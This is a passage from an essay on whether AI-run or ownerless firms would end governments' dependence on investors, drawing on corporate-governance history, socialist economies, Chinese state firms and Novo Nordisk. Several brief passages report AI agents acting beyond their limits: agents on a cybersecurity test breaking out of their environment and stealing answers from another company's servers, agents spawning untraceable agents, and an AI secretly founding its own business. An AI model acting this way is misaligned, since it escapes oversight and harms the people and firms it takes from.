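American law may already allow companies without owners in limited circumstances. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, discusses an idea from the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, in which a person sets up an LLC, signs an operating agreement that binds it to follow an AI system's decisions, and then withdraws as the last member. A model statute for American states dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. But Fagan notes that the statute does not list this rule among those that an operating agreement cannot change, so a founder might be able to override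 it in the agreement. New York allows 180 days or another period that the agreement sets. It is uncertain how long such a company could lawfully continue.

### How an AI agent could lose its owner

Fagan's main concern is AI that has no traceable owner, whatever the law intended. One example is an automated newsletter, in which a program collects news stories from the internet, arranges them by topic, emails them to subscribers and takes the payments. If the record of who owned the program disappeared, the program would go on publishing and collecting money.

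A program could end up without an owner in several ways. Its owner might lose track of it if it contains no identifying information. A program might also create another program without being instructed to. The economist Tyler Cowen raised this possibility in 2023 and suggested that nobody would own the new program. Or a creator might deliberately make a program untraceable, for instance by having it pay its bills from an anonymous cryptocurrency address.

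A deliberately untraceable program may only look unowned. Fagan describes creators who could program such an AI to collect fees and secretly pass the money to them. The tax office could not find these people, but they would still be investing owners, because they would receive the profit and could shut the program down or move the money if returns fell. The residual claim is vacant only when nobody receives the money, as with the lost newsletter.

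Unowned AI could spread because it is hard to tax. Suppose two newsletters, identical except that one has an owner and the other is unowned and untraceable, each cost 80 to produce and bring in 100. With a 25 percent profit tax, the owned newsletter keeps 15 of its profit of 20. The unowned one pays no tax, so it could cut its price until it brought in only 95 and still keep 15. Customers who did not care whether their newsletter had an owner would gradually move to the cheaper one.

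Fagan therefore proposes rules that give every such program an owner. A creator who can be traced owns the program under the old doctrine of accession, by which a newborn calf belongs to the owner of the cow. Fagan imagines a company, Parent, Inc., whose AI secretly sets up its own business using Parent's discoveries. Fagan argues that Parent should own that business too, because otherwise companies would have less reason to develop such AI.

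Who should own an untraceable program depends on where it runs. If it runs on a server that only one firm uses, that firm should own it. If it runs on a commercial cloud service, whoever first breaks its encryption and takes control should own it, much as a hunter comes to own a wild animal by catching it. If capturing the program would cost more than it is worth, the government or a charity could offer a bounty. Fagan argues against automatically making the government the owner, because the government would control nothing until somebody captured the program, and competitors would have no reason to try.

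These rules would let the government tax the profits again, but they would also create investing owners. Whoever captured the newsletter could keep its profit, sell the newsletter, or close it if taxes rose too far. A government that wanted the output without depending on an investor would have to take over the program itself. Fagan allows for this in some cases, such as a cheap automated service that helps people on low incomes file tax returns.

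### Whether humans will keep the surplus

The simplest reason to expect humans to keep the profits is that people build AI systems to earn money from them. Fagan expects Parent to demand whatever its AI earns, perhaps through an instruction in the original code, and observes that owners today usually identify themselves and collect their profits. The law mostly supports owners. American corporations must have human directors, and Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, says that AI agents cannot legally hold assets today. Several American states have considered bills denying AI legal personhood. Argentina's change of course suggests that companies with no humans are politically difficult even for a government that wants them.

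Pearson nevertheless expects some agents to become "untethered", meaning that nobody can usefully trace their actions to an accountable person or organisation. People already untether agents on purpose. A creator may die, or live in a country that courts elsewhere cannot reach. One agent may start another, which starts another, until the link to the first creator means little. Anyone can run open-source agents on their own computer, and several people may have modified the same model. An agent could pay a person to open a bank account for it. That person would nominally own the money, while the agent decided how to use it.

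The essay starts from the existence of such agents and is mainly about how to control them, so it shows that detachment is possible but not how common it will be. An owner can temporarily lose control of an agent and still keep every legal right to what it earns. In the essay's opening example, the owner was never in doubt. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test broke out of their restricted environment and stole the answers from the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Pearson notes that Hugging Face would have known exactly whom to sue.

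Supporters of the Delaware draft argue that a ban would not stop AI from running companies on its own. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, warn that without a lawful form this business will move abroad and onto anonymous networks beyond the reach of any court, but they give no figures on how much would move. They also have an interest in the outcome, since Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and John Nay heads Norm Ai, which leads the state's industry partnership.

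Pearson points out that an unregistered agent operating outside the law could not safely buy property, enforce contracts or keep money with a bank. It would still need computing power, hardware and energy, which people sell through channels that governments can supervise. These limits would not stop an agent from earning money, but they would restrict what it could do with its profits and so weaken its outside option.

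Detachment is easiest for small online services such as the newsletter, which can move from one server to another. A steelworks needs land, permits and a power connection, each of which normally requires a named party. A government may also be unable to ignore the loss of a steelworks, as it could the closure of a newsletter. Production on that scale is more likely to lose its investing owner because the law changes or shareholders stop paying attention than because an agent escapes. States, foundations and passive shareholders already own very large firms, and an AI system could take over managing any of these firms without a change of owner.

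## Withholding by the human owners of AI-run firms

The family that owns the AI-managed delivery firm could tell the AI to build a new depot only if it would return more than 5 percent after tax, and to pay the money out otherwise. As with the fund that follows a written rule, raising the profit tax from 50 to 60 percent would then stop the AI from building a depot that would earn 12 percent before tax. The government would lose the depot, just as it would if the family still managed the firm.

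Human ownership is the simplest way governments could stay dependent on investors after automation, because all five conditions of the mechanism hold here. The argument assumes that owners still supply the money, compare returns and can move their money elsewhere, and that the government suffers when they move it. These assumptions do not depend on who manages the firm, but large companies fitted some of them poorly long before AI.

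### Owners who do not decide

Unlike a family that owns its firm outright, shareholders in a large company usually can't overrule the manager. Berle and Means argued in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) that people who put their wealth into such a company surrender that wealth to whoever controls the company, and may become "merely recipient of the wages of capital".

The figures came from an earlier article by Means, the economist of the pair. *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (Means 1931) defined control as the power to choose the board of directors, and examined who held it in the 200 largest American nonfinancial companies. At the end of 1929 these companies had nearly half of the country's nonfinancial corporate wealth. Managers controlled 44 percent of the companies, with 58 percent of the group's wealth. People who owned at least half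 the shares controlled only 11 percent of the companies, with 6 percent of the wealth.

At the Pennsylvania Railroad, the largest shareholder held about a third of one percent of the shares, and the top twenty together 2.7 percent. A small shareholder could ignore the annual election or sign the vote over to a committee picked by the managers, who could in effect choose their own successors. Means admitted that many of the classifications were careful guesses. Shareholders sometimes revolted, as at the Childs restaurant chain, where a minority group threw out managers who had allegedly tried to turn the customers into vegetarians. Cheffins and Bank's *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* surveys later challenges to the thesis and concludes that American companies vary, but that the separation of ownership and control is still a suitable reference point.

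Managers may care less about returns than owners do. If managers decide whether to invest, one who would rather run a bigger company than a more profitable one might build the depot despite a 60 percent tax and pay the shareholders less. The tax would then not reduce investment in the country.

Economists have mostly assumed that managers don't behave this way. A book chapter, *The Separation of Ownership and Control*, traces a second idea of separation to the Yale economist Irving Fisher. In this tradition the firm's only goal is to maximise its value, and the differing wishes of its shareholders do not matter. Suppose one shareholder wants cash now and another is saving for retirement. A project that costs 100 and returns 112 in a year is worth about 106.7 today if the market interest rate is 5 percent. Both shareholders gain if the firm goes ahead, because the one who wants cash can sell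 some shares at the higher price. The manager can therefore use the interest rate to judge the project without knowing anything about the shareholders.

A rule this simple is easy to give to an AI system. Human managers may depart from it because they like large offices or fear closing a plant in their home town. An AI manager that followed it strictly would respond to a tax rise more as the owners would want, so automation could make investment more sensitive to policy in companies whose owners had lost control. This depends on the AI being given that rule, since an AI told to maximise market share would build regardless of the tax rise.

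### Shareholders who cannot leave

Today's largest shareholders are asset managers, which invest other people's savings for a fee. *Exit, Control, and Politics* (Braun 2022) argues that they have gained control over companies but largely lost the option of selling their shares. Two of them, BlackRock and Vanguard, together often hold close to 20 percent of a large American company, and could not sell such a stake without driving down the price. Many of their funds also track an index, so they hold every company on a list and cannot drop one just because its prospects have worsened. American mutual funds replaced around 70 percent of their shares each year in the late 1980s, a figure that has since fallen to around 30 percent.

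Companies also need shareholders' money less than the standard account suggests. Braun calculates that nonfinancial American companies fund the vast majority of their investment from retained profits, and that since the 1980s they have paid out more to shareholders than they have raised by selling shares. This weakens the premise that owners supply the funds. The finding may not apply to a young AI company that spends more than it earns and has to persuade investors to pay for each new data centre, and Braun's article predates the current building boom.

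Braun's article is about the power of finance over companies, and "exit" in it means selling the shares of a particular company. It does not follow that governments have less to fear from investors who cannot exit. An index fund that cannot sell its shares in a carmaker does nothing to stop the carmaker from cancelling a factory. Whoever controls the retained profits makes that decision, and can instead build abroad or return the money to shareholders. Listed American companies spent an average of $51 billion a quarter on buying back their own shares between 2000 and 2010, and $106 billion between 2011 and 2021. If an AI system took over the management of such a company, it would take over this choice as well.

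According to Braun, the largest owners are asset managers, which charge a percentage of the assets they hold and so care more about share prices in general than about any one company. In 2020, after the Federal Reserve's purchases of financial assets had set off a rally, rising prices added $29 billion to the industry's gross revenue, while new customers' money added only $5 billion. Owners like these have reason to resist a tax that would lower share prices across the market, but less reason to care where one company builds its next plant.

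Asset managers would also find it harder to withhold investment unnoticed. No single firm is to blame when thousands each shelve a project, but politicians can see how BlackRock votes its shares, and both American parties have attacked the large asset managers for how they use their votes. If asset managers openly instructed AI-run companies to stop investing until a tax fell, the government would know whom to regulate.

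### What automation changes

AI may raise the return on a project, which would let the government tax its profit more heavily before the owner abandons the project. The highest profit tax the owner will accept is 1 − a/r, where r is the project's return before tax and a is the return on an untaxed alternative. If the alternative returns 5 percent and automation raises the project's return from 12 to 20 percent, this limit rises from about 58 percent to 75 percent. But firms abroad can use the same AI. If the alternative's return rises in the same proportion, to about 8.3 percent, the limit falls back to 58 percent.

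AI managers could also react sooner to a proposed tax. A board might discuss a tax bill for months, whereas an AI manager could recalculate every planned project on the day a party publishes its manifesto. Przeworski and Wallerstein found that the state depends most on owners when they see a tax coming. With AI managers, that dependence might take effect before the election, while voters could still change their minds. Speed helps the government too, because if firms restored their plans as quickly as they had dropped them, a finance minister could withdraw a failed tax without losing years of investment. But if many companies relied on the same few AI models, their forecasts would not be independent, and one mistaken prediction about tax policy could stop all their projects at once.

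Owners can choose which country to build computing capacity in, but mostly cannot move it afterwards. Suppose a data centre costs 1,000 million and will earn 300 million a year above its running costs for five years, after which its chips need replacing. Ignoring interest, it makes a profit of 500 million. A levy of 150 million a year, announced in advance, would cut its total earnings to 750 million, below the construction cost, so the owner would build in another country. If the government announces the same levy after construction, the owner still earns 150 million a year by keeping the machines on and would earn nothing by switching them off. The owner regains the power to withhold investment when the chips need replacing. This happens sooner than with a steelworks, so a government that imposes a surprise levy has only a few years before it needs new investment.

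Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, warn that AI companies might deter strict oversight merely by threatening to relocate. They point to Singapore, where the technology industry produced 17.7 percent of national output in 2024. They add that a state that controls the grid has leverage too, because it can refuse to supply data centres with electricity. Data centres worldwide will need about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than twice as much as now.

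A cancelled project doesn't always put pressure on a government. In 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, gave up its plan for a very large data centre at Zeewolde in the Netherlands after the Dutch Senate had urged the government to delay it. Policy ended the investment, but opponents welcomed the cancellation because they had objected to the land and electricity the centre would use.

### How much a government would lose

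The United States now has a great deal of AI investment to lose. Its economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while business investment rose 12.7 percent and investment in information processing equipment rose 37.4 percent (Wiseman 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Business investment grew at its fastest rate since 2020 (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker 2026) attributes almost all the growth in investment to AI and notes that spending on buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025.

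Estimates of AI's contribution to growth vary widely:

- The economist Jason Furman calculated in September 2025 that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American growth in the first half of that year.
- PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reported in August that AI could be driving around one-third of growth.
- Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, put the contribution of AI-related investment at about 1.3 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

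Spending figures alone overstate what the country would lose if the spending stopped. Gross domestic product measures domestic output, so statisticians subtract imports. If a company cancels a data centre that would have cost 100, including 70 for imported chips, domestic output falls by 30 at first. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the third quarter AI-related investment added about as much to growth as AI-related imports took away. It suggests that spending on this equipment may do little for the rest of the economy in the short run, except where it pays for building data centres and power stations.

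If AI investment fell, some of the people and materials it uses would also find other uses. Baker describes businesses that cannot get construction workers because of the AI boom, and Rainey reports that data centres have squeezed out home building, so some of those workers could build houses instead. A fall in AI share prices may be the larger danger. Baker attributes the strong growth in consumer spending to gains in share prices, so such a fall could lead even households with no connection to a data centre to spend less.

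These figures measure a boom in building AI, and people still manage most of the companies involved. They show how exposed the American economy is to the decisions of those companies' owners, but they aren't evidence that any government has dropped a policy because of that exposure.

Automation also weakens the penalty from voters that Lindblom described. A data centre that cost as much as Tesla's factory in Brandenburg would need many builders for a few years and then only a small permanent staff. Once AI-run firms had replaced most of their workers, a government that drove away investment would mainly lose future tax revenue. The finance ministry would notice this long before voters, who might not notice until the government cut pensions or schools several years later, and might then blame something else. The government would therefore worry less about losing the next election and more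 about funding its budget, though with low debt it could probably ignore the budget problem for several years.

### Refusing to sell a product

Owners can also put pressure on a government by refusing to sell something they already make, without cancelling any investment. This deprives particular customers of the product immediately, whereas withholding investment reduces what the country can produce later. The owners can also resume sales whenever they choose.

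In June 2024 Apple said it would not release Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, to users in the European Union that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology platforms to open parts of their systems to competitors, and said complying might compromise users' privacy and security. A month later Meta said it would withhold from the EU its next models that could process images, because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable.

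Both decisions could have come from comparing returns, since a company that breaks the Act risks a fine of up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. But Apple's delay put little pressure on the EU. Europeans lost some convenience but no jobs, and Apple released the features on European iPhones in spring 2025, while the law was still in force. Apple may simply have needed more time to work out how to comply. Publicly blaming the law was also a way to lobby against it.

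The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using the AI company Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) draws the following account from a later court opinion. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

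In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He argued that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, even where the law has not yet caught up with it. He also argued that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary, but that today's AI systems are not reliable enough to power them.

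None of these reasons concerns Anthropic's earnings. An owner who withholds because of low returns will go ahead if the tax falls or the price rises far enough. Anthropic did not ask for a higher price, and a tax cut would not have met either objection. The refusal also put money at risk. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company later gave the court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Anthropic also did not try to make its refusal disruptive for the government. It offered to keep supplying Claude for every other purpose, and to help the department move to another provider if it preferred one.

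Amodei's statement is the company's own account, and profit could have played some part because a reputation for principle might attract customers and staff. But a company that considered only its returns over the next few years would probably have signed.

The government acted against Anthropic in a way it could not have acted against thousands of anonymous investors. In early March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the decision in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., arguing that it was unconstitutional retaliation for the refusal. In April the court declined to suspend the designation, weighing the military's wartime needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". On 25 September the court upheld it by two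 votes to one.

Anthropic also sued in a federal court in California under a different law. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim". In Washington, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

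People, not Claude, made this refusal. The owner of an AI-run firm could still instruct its AI manager to earn a minimum return and to refuse certain customers or uses. A government could meet the return requirement by cutting a tax. To get round a refusal, it would have to compel the firm or find another supplier, and the cost would depend on how easily it could replace the service.

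## How firms without investing owners have behaved

No country has handed its steelworks and power stations to AI systems that have no owner. The closest available test of whether governments escape the investors' veto when there are no investors comes from other firms without ordinary investors. In the 1980s, about a third of the world's people lived in communist states, where private investors owned hardly any large firms. Examples today include Chinese state banks and a Danish drug maker controlled by a foundation.

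### Socialist firms that always wanted to invest

In a centrally planned economy the state owned the factories and decided which new ones to build. Nobody could respond to a tax by moving a factory's profits abroad, so capital strikes did not occur. The problem instead was that firms wanted to invest far more than the country could supply.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai distinguished two kinds of economy in *Resource constrained versus demand constrained systems* (1979). In a demand-constrained economy, firms could make more but lack customers. In a resource-constrained economy, firms have customers but stop producing when labour, materials or machines run out. Kornai placed the classical socialist economy in the resource-constrained group and linked this to how its firms paid for things.

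A firm has a hard budget constraint if it can spend only what its own finances allow, so a bakery that loses money year after year has to close. The constraint is soft if the firm can rely on somebody else, usually the state, to cover its losses through subsidies, tax exemptions or cheap loans.

Suppose a project costs 100 and has an even chance of returning 150 or 40. It gains 50 or loses 60, an average loss of 5, so an owner who bears the losses turns it down. If the state covers any loss, the firm gains 50 or nothing, so its manager has a strong reason to apply for the money. Almost any project with some chance of success looks attractive to the manager on these terms.

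Managers everywhere tend to want a bigger plant, which brings prestige and more staff, but in a market economy the fear of losses holds them back. In planned economies, managers lacked that fear and their demand for investment was close to insatiable, which Kornai called investment hunger. He compared the economy to a hydraulic system in which firms pump out all the spare labour and materials. Planners had to ration supplies, builders started more projects than they could finish, and shoppers queued.

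Two of the five conditions for structural dependence were missing in Hungary. The state controlled major investments itself, and managers had little concern for the net return. If the government had raised its tax on profits from 50 to 60 percent, a manager could have asked the ministry for a larger subsidy and kept applying for new machines. The government was constrained by limited resources rather than by investors. Steel used for a new factory could not also be used for washing machines, so the government could invest more only by leaving its citizens with less to buy.

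Even Stalin's power to accumulate capital had limits, and *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison, 2005) includes evidence on them in its survey of research in the Soviet archives. One likely limit in any such economy is effort, because people have less reason to work hard when their wages buy little.

Soft budgets have also persisted since the end of central planning. In *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, Guriev uses them to explain why governments hold on to state firms that do badly. If the officials who supervise a failing firm sold it, they would have to recognise the loss and expose their own failure. They prefer to keep it going and hope it recovers, and their support gives it an advantage over private competitors. Since the argument concerns the officials, it would apply equally to a state firm with an AI manager.

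### Managers who hid what they could produce

Socialist managers were usually willing to invest, but they often produced less than they could. In the 1950s the American economist Joseph Berliner learned from interviews with Soviet émigrés that factory managers routinely kept some capacity in reserve and hid it from their superiors. The reserve protected them against bad luck, such as a late delivery, and against the higher targets that planners set after a good year.

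Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, describes the use of current performance to set future targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning. A manager has to weigh a higher reward now against a more demanding target later. The resulting loss of effort or output is called the ratchet effect.

Suppose a factory can make 120 units a year, but the planners believe it can make only 100 and set that as the target. The manager gets a bonus of 1,000 for meeting the target and 10 for each unit above it. Each unit beyond the first 100 brings the manager extra work and worry, which a payment of 4 would just offset. If the factory beats its target, this year's output becomes next year's target. After two years the manager moves to another job.

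| Manager's choice | Output, year 1 | Output, year 2 | Total bonus | Cost of extra effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the spare capacity at once | 120 | 120 | 2,200 | 160 | 2,040 |
| Hide it until year 2 | 100 | 120 | 2,200 | 80 | 2,120 |
| Target guaranteed to stay at 100 | 120 | 120 | 2,400 | 160 | 2,240 |

A manager who reveals the capacity earns 200 extra in the first year but must make 120 units in the second just to earn the basic bonus. Hiding it earns the same total bonus for half the extra effort, and the state loses 20 units. If the planners could guarantee that the old target would stay, the manager would produce 120 units in both years.

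Owners in Przeworski and Wallerstein's model similarly invest less when they expect a tax rise. In both cases the government would do better if it could commit to its future policy, but it usually can't.

In *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) model a planner who deals with a firm for two years without knowing whether its productivity is high or low. The planner can rewrite the reward scheme after seeing the first year's output, so a productive firm may imitate an unproductive one to avoid tougher terms in the second year. This is the ratchet effect. The planner can sometimes get the firm to reveal its productivity, but may have to offer first-year terms that it would not offer if there were only one year. The ratchet effect may therefore leave the planner worse off even when the firm hides nothing.

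Soviet planners tried to solve part of the problem. Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model*, analysed a reform that began in 1971 and let each enterprise choose its own target. The planners proposed a target and a bonus, and the enterprise could raise or lower both. With a proposed target of 100 and a bonus of 1,000, the rates might be:

- 10 for each unit by which the enterprise raised its target
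- 7 for each unit it produced above the target it had chosen
- a deduction of 13 for each unit by which it fell short

A factory that can make 120 units, and does, gets 1,200 if it promised 120, but only 1,140 if it promised 100 and 1,170 if it promised 130. An accurate promise earns the most as long as the three rates stay in that order. But this removes the reason to understate capacity only within a single plan. As Weitzman pointed out, an enterprise could still suspect that a conspicuous success would increase its burden later. The reform reduced that problem by fixing the terms for five years.

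The ratchet effect also occurs outside communist economies, but it depends on the alternatives people have. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, ran an experiment in which firms could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. Participants held back substantially when there was no competition in the labour market, but hardly at all when there was, because someone who can leave for another employer need not fear being punished for working well. An outside option therefore had the opposite effect from the one it has on investment. Evidence from real companies is harder to interpret. *The Ratchet Effect*, which uses surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019, shows that earlier tests can detect the effect where none exists.

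All five conditions held for the Soviet manager if we substitute effort for money. The manager controlled how hard the factory worked, cared about the bonus, could choose an easier year instead, and expected the planners to react. The state needed the output, but it had no clear sign of the loss. When investors cancel factories, investment falls, and a finance minister can connect the fall to a tax. A factory that makes 100 units when it could make 120 looks the same as one that can make only 100. Hidden capacity therefore reduced the state's output without giving managers an effective veto over its policies. Planners who suspected it could just as easily respond by raising targets further.

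### Firms that belonged to nobody

Yugoslavia's firms are the closest historical case to a business that makes its own decisions and has no investing owner. Yugoslavia broke with the Soviet Union in 1948 and from 1950 gave workers' councils a formal role in running its firms. Under the doctrine of social property, neither the state nor the workers owned the firms. Workers shared what was left after taxes and other costs, but could not sell the firm or take any part of it with them when they left. Reforms in 1965 gave firms more say over how much of their income to invest.

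In *The Firm in Illyria* (1958), Benjamin Ward analysed how such a firm would respond to the market. He assumed that its members would maximise income per worker, whereas an ordinary firm maximises total profit. This difference can make the two kinds of firm respond in opposite ways.

Suppose the firm pays fixed charges of 500 a year, and its output is 100 times the square root of the number of workers. At a price of 1 per unit, income per worker is highest with 100 workers, who make 1,000 units and keep 5 each after the fixed charges. If the price rises to 1.25, the same 100 workers would get 7.50 each. But 64 workers could make 800 units, sell them for 1,000, and share the remaining 500, getting 7.81 each. A higher price therefore leads this firm to produce less.

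Ward's firm also responds oddly to a higher fixed tax, taking on more people to spread it. If the government increases the fixed charges from 500 to 600, the original 100 workers would get 4 each, but with 144 workers the firm makes 1,200 units and everyone gets 4.17. An ordinary owner would ignore a fixed tax or, if it were heavy enough, close the firm. The response of Ward's firm is predictable, but it would reward a government for taxing the firm, because the tax raises employment.

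In 1970, Eirik Furubotn and Svetozar Pejovich raised a different problem in *Property Rights and the Behavior of the Firm in a Socialist State*. Workers could either pay themselves more or leave money in the firm to buy machines. A worker who put 100 in a savings account at 5 percent would earn interest and keep the 100. If the worker left it in the firm instead, he or she would share in the extra income only until retiring or changing jobs, and would never get the 100 back.

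The machine has to earn enough to make up for this. If a worker expects to stay for T years and the savings account pays a rate i, the machine has to earn at least

i / (1 − (1 + i)^(−T))

a year for leaving the money in the firm to be worthwhile. At 5 percent, that is 8 percent for someone with 20 years to go, 13 percent for someone with 10 and 23 percent for someone with 5. An ordinary owner would buy a machine that earned 12 percent a year indefinitely. Workers who expected to leave within 10 years would vote against it, even with no tax at all. This firm has a hurdle rate, and the age of its workforce helps to set it.

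The evidence from Yugoslavia supports these predictions only in part. Researchers have found little sign that firms regularly cut output when prices rose. One reason is that the workers who would have had to leave were members, and law and custom made it hard to dismiss them. It is more plausible that firms were reluctant to hire. Yugoslavia had high open unemployment while its socialist neighbours complained of labour shortages, although people were also leaving the countryside faster than any industry could have absorbed them. Saul Estrin's *Self-Management* (1983) found that pay gaps between firms widened after the 1965 reforms. This fits Ward's theory, in which a prosperous firm has no reason to share its income with newcomers.

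Yugoslavia invested a large share of its output, often around 30 percent, but much of the money came from banks, frequently at interest rates below inflation. The high investment is therefore weaker evidence against Furubotn and Pejovich's theory than it seems. A loan at such a rate let a firm buy a machine without cutting its workers' pay, because inflation eroded the debt and future employees repaid the rest. After 1965, firms relied more on bank credit and less on their own savings, as the theory would predict. When they could not repay, local politicians and banks often rescued them, so these firms also had what Kornai called a soft budget constraint.

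Yugoslav workers could pay out their firm's income as wages instead of investing it. They cared about income per worker during their own time at the firm, and no one would benefit from the firm's value after leaving it. Cheap credit financed investment, so the government faced inflation and bad debts instead of a capital strike. It never learned how little the firms would have invested if they had had to pay for it themselves.

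### Chinese state firms in the 2008 crisis

China offers a more direct comparison, because state and private firms operated side by side when the global financial crisis hit in 2008. *China's Pseudo-monetary Policy* (Deng, Morck and colleagues, 2015) studied how each group responded to the government's call for more investment.

The profits of non-financial state firms fell by 24.5 percent in 2008, and 45.5 percent of these firms were losing money. An official index of business confidence reached a record low at the start of 2009. In Block's theory, such a fall in confidence reduces investment.

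State firms' fixed investment, adjusted for inflation, grew at an annual rate of 21.09 percent in the last quarter of 2008, 38.50 percent in the first quarter of 2009 and 45.30 percent in the second. Before the crisis, it had typically grown about ten percentage points more slowly than investment at other firms. Investment growth at firms outside state control stayed at its usual level throughout 2009.

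The money came from state-owned banks, and the four largest commercial ones lent an additional 2.31 trillion yuan in the first quarter of 2009, more than in the whole of 2008. Deng and colleagues argue that neither banks nor firms could have expected to maximise profit by expanding so abruptly at such a time. They attribute the surge to the Communist Party's control over careers. The Party promotes, demotes and transfers the heads of major state firms, and in 2009 the commission that supervises these firms judged their performance partly by their contributions to the stimulus.

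The Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the biggest of the four banks, had the best record but responded less eagerly, increasing its lending by 25.9 percent in 2009, compared with an average of 36.5 percent at the other three. The Party later promoted the heads of the other three banks to its Central Committee, but not the head of this one. Four cases are too few to prove that the Party rewarded bankers for lending more, but other bankers could still draw that conclusion.

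The government got the amount of investment it wanted but had much less control over what the firms bought. Executives had to spend quickly without harming their results, because bonuses made up about two-thirds of their pay and they faced a review after three years. A new production line takes time to plan and may lose money at first, whereas land was quick to buy and had been rising in price. By the end of 2009, 94 of the firms under central government control owned or controlled property developers, although property was a core business for only 16 of them.

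Deng and colleagues examined land auctions in eight large cities and found that centrally controlled state firms paid on average 16 percent more than other buyers. The state firms' share of residential land purchases by value rose from about 15 percent in 2008 to about 33 percent in early 2010. Land prices, adjusted for quality, almost doubled during 2009. In April 2010 the supervising commission discouraged the firms from bidding further.

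The state firms lacked one condition, control by somebody outside the government. Beijing could give executives reasons to obey, so it did not have to make investment attractive to owners. The executives' personal interests shaped the result. An executive who expected to move on in three years, like a Yugoslav worker close to retirement, had little reason to care what the firm would be worth in ten.

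The comparison has two weaknesses. Private firms may have kept investing partly because the stimulus brought them customers, so their steady growth does not show what they would have done without it. Deng and colleagues also cannot rule out that only the bankers were under pressure, and that they offered state firms such good loan terms that executives borrowed for profit, not because they were ordered to invest. Either way, a government that controlled the banks did not need to persuade investors.

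### Foundations and Novo Nordisk

The firms in China and Eastern Europe answered to one-party states. In Northern Europe, foundations control some large companies that compete on world markets under elected governments. Danish examples include the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. An industrial foundation usually begins when a founder permanently gives it a controlling stake in a business. Its charter sets out the board's duties, which often include keeping control of the company and giving money to research or charity.

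*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) compared companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange and found that foundation-owned ones performed no worse than the rest. Economists might have expected them to do badly, since nobody on the board gets richer when profits rise. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) found that foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in investment, finance and employment.

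These findings suggest that firms can invest steadily for decades without a person who keeps the profit. They do not prove that foundation ownership causes the difference, because founders tend to give foundations businesses that are already successful. The studies also did not test whether foundation-owned companies cut investment less than others when a government raises taxes, which is the question that matters most for structural dependence.

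Denmark has depended heavily on one such company, Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes and weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. In 2023 the company's stock market value exceeded Denmark's yearly output, and by the first official estimates the economy would not have grown that year without the pharmaceutical industry. After Novo Nordisk's sales weakened, the Danish government cut its 2025 growth forecast in August of that year from 3 percent to 1.4 percent, partly because of the company. In September Novo Nordisk announced it would cut about 9,000 of its 78,400 jobs, around 5,000 of them in Denmark.

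Although it is a charity, the Novo Nordisk Foundation has intervened in Novo Nordisk as a family with a controlling stake might. In the autumn of 2025 it pushed for a faster overhaul of the company's board than the directors would accept. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, became the company's chair as well.

Novo Nordisk does, however, have investors. The foundation's holding company has about 77 percent of the votes but only about 28 percent of the shares. Outside shareholders own most of the rest and are entitled to the same dividends per share. The company pays its top managers partly in shares, so they too lose money when the share price falls. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 9,000 jobs a company owned entirely by its foundation would have cut.

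All five conditions were at least partly present in this case. The foundation controls the company and needs its profits to pay for grants. The foundation's charter weakens one condition by preventing it from selling control and putting all its money elsewhere. But the company can still choose where to build. It announced an investment of more than 42 billion kroner in the Danish town of Kalundborg in November 2023 and a 4.1 billion dollar plant in North Carolina in June 2024. A Danish finance minister planning a much higher tax on drug companies would have to consider that this company, like any other multinational, could build elsewhere.

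The losses of 2025 came about because Novo Nordisk was losing customers to its American competitor Eli Lilly and to cheaper copies of its drugs in the United States. They were not a penalty for anything the Danish government had done, and no change in Danish tax policy would have brought the customers back. A country can therefore be badly exposed to a company's fortunes even when the company's investment does not depend on the government's policies.

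### The people who ran these firms

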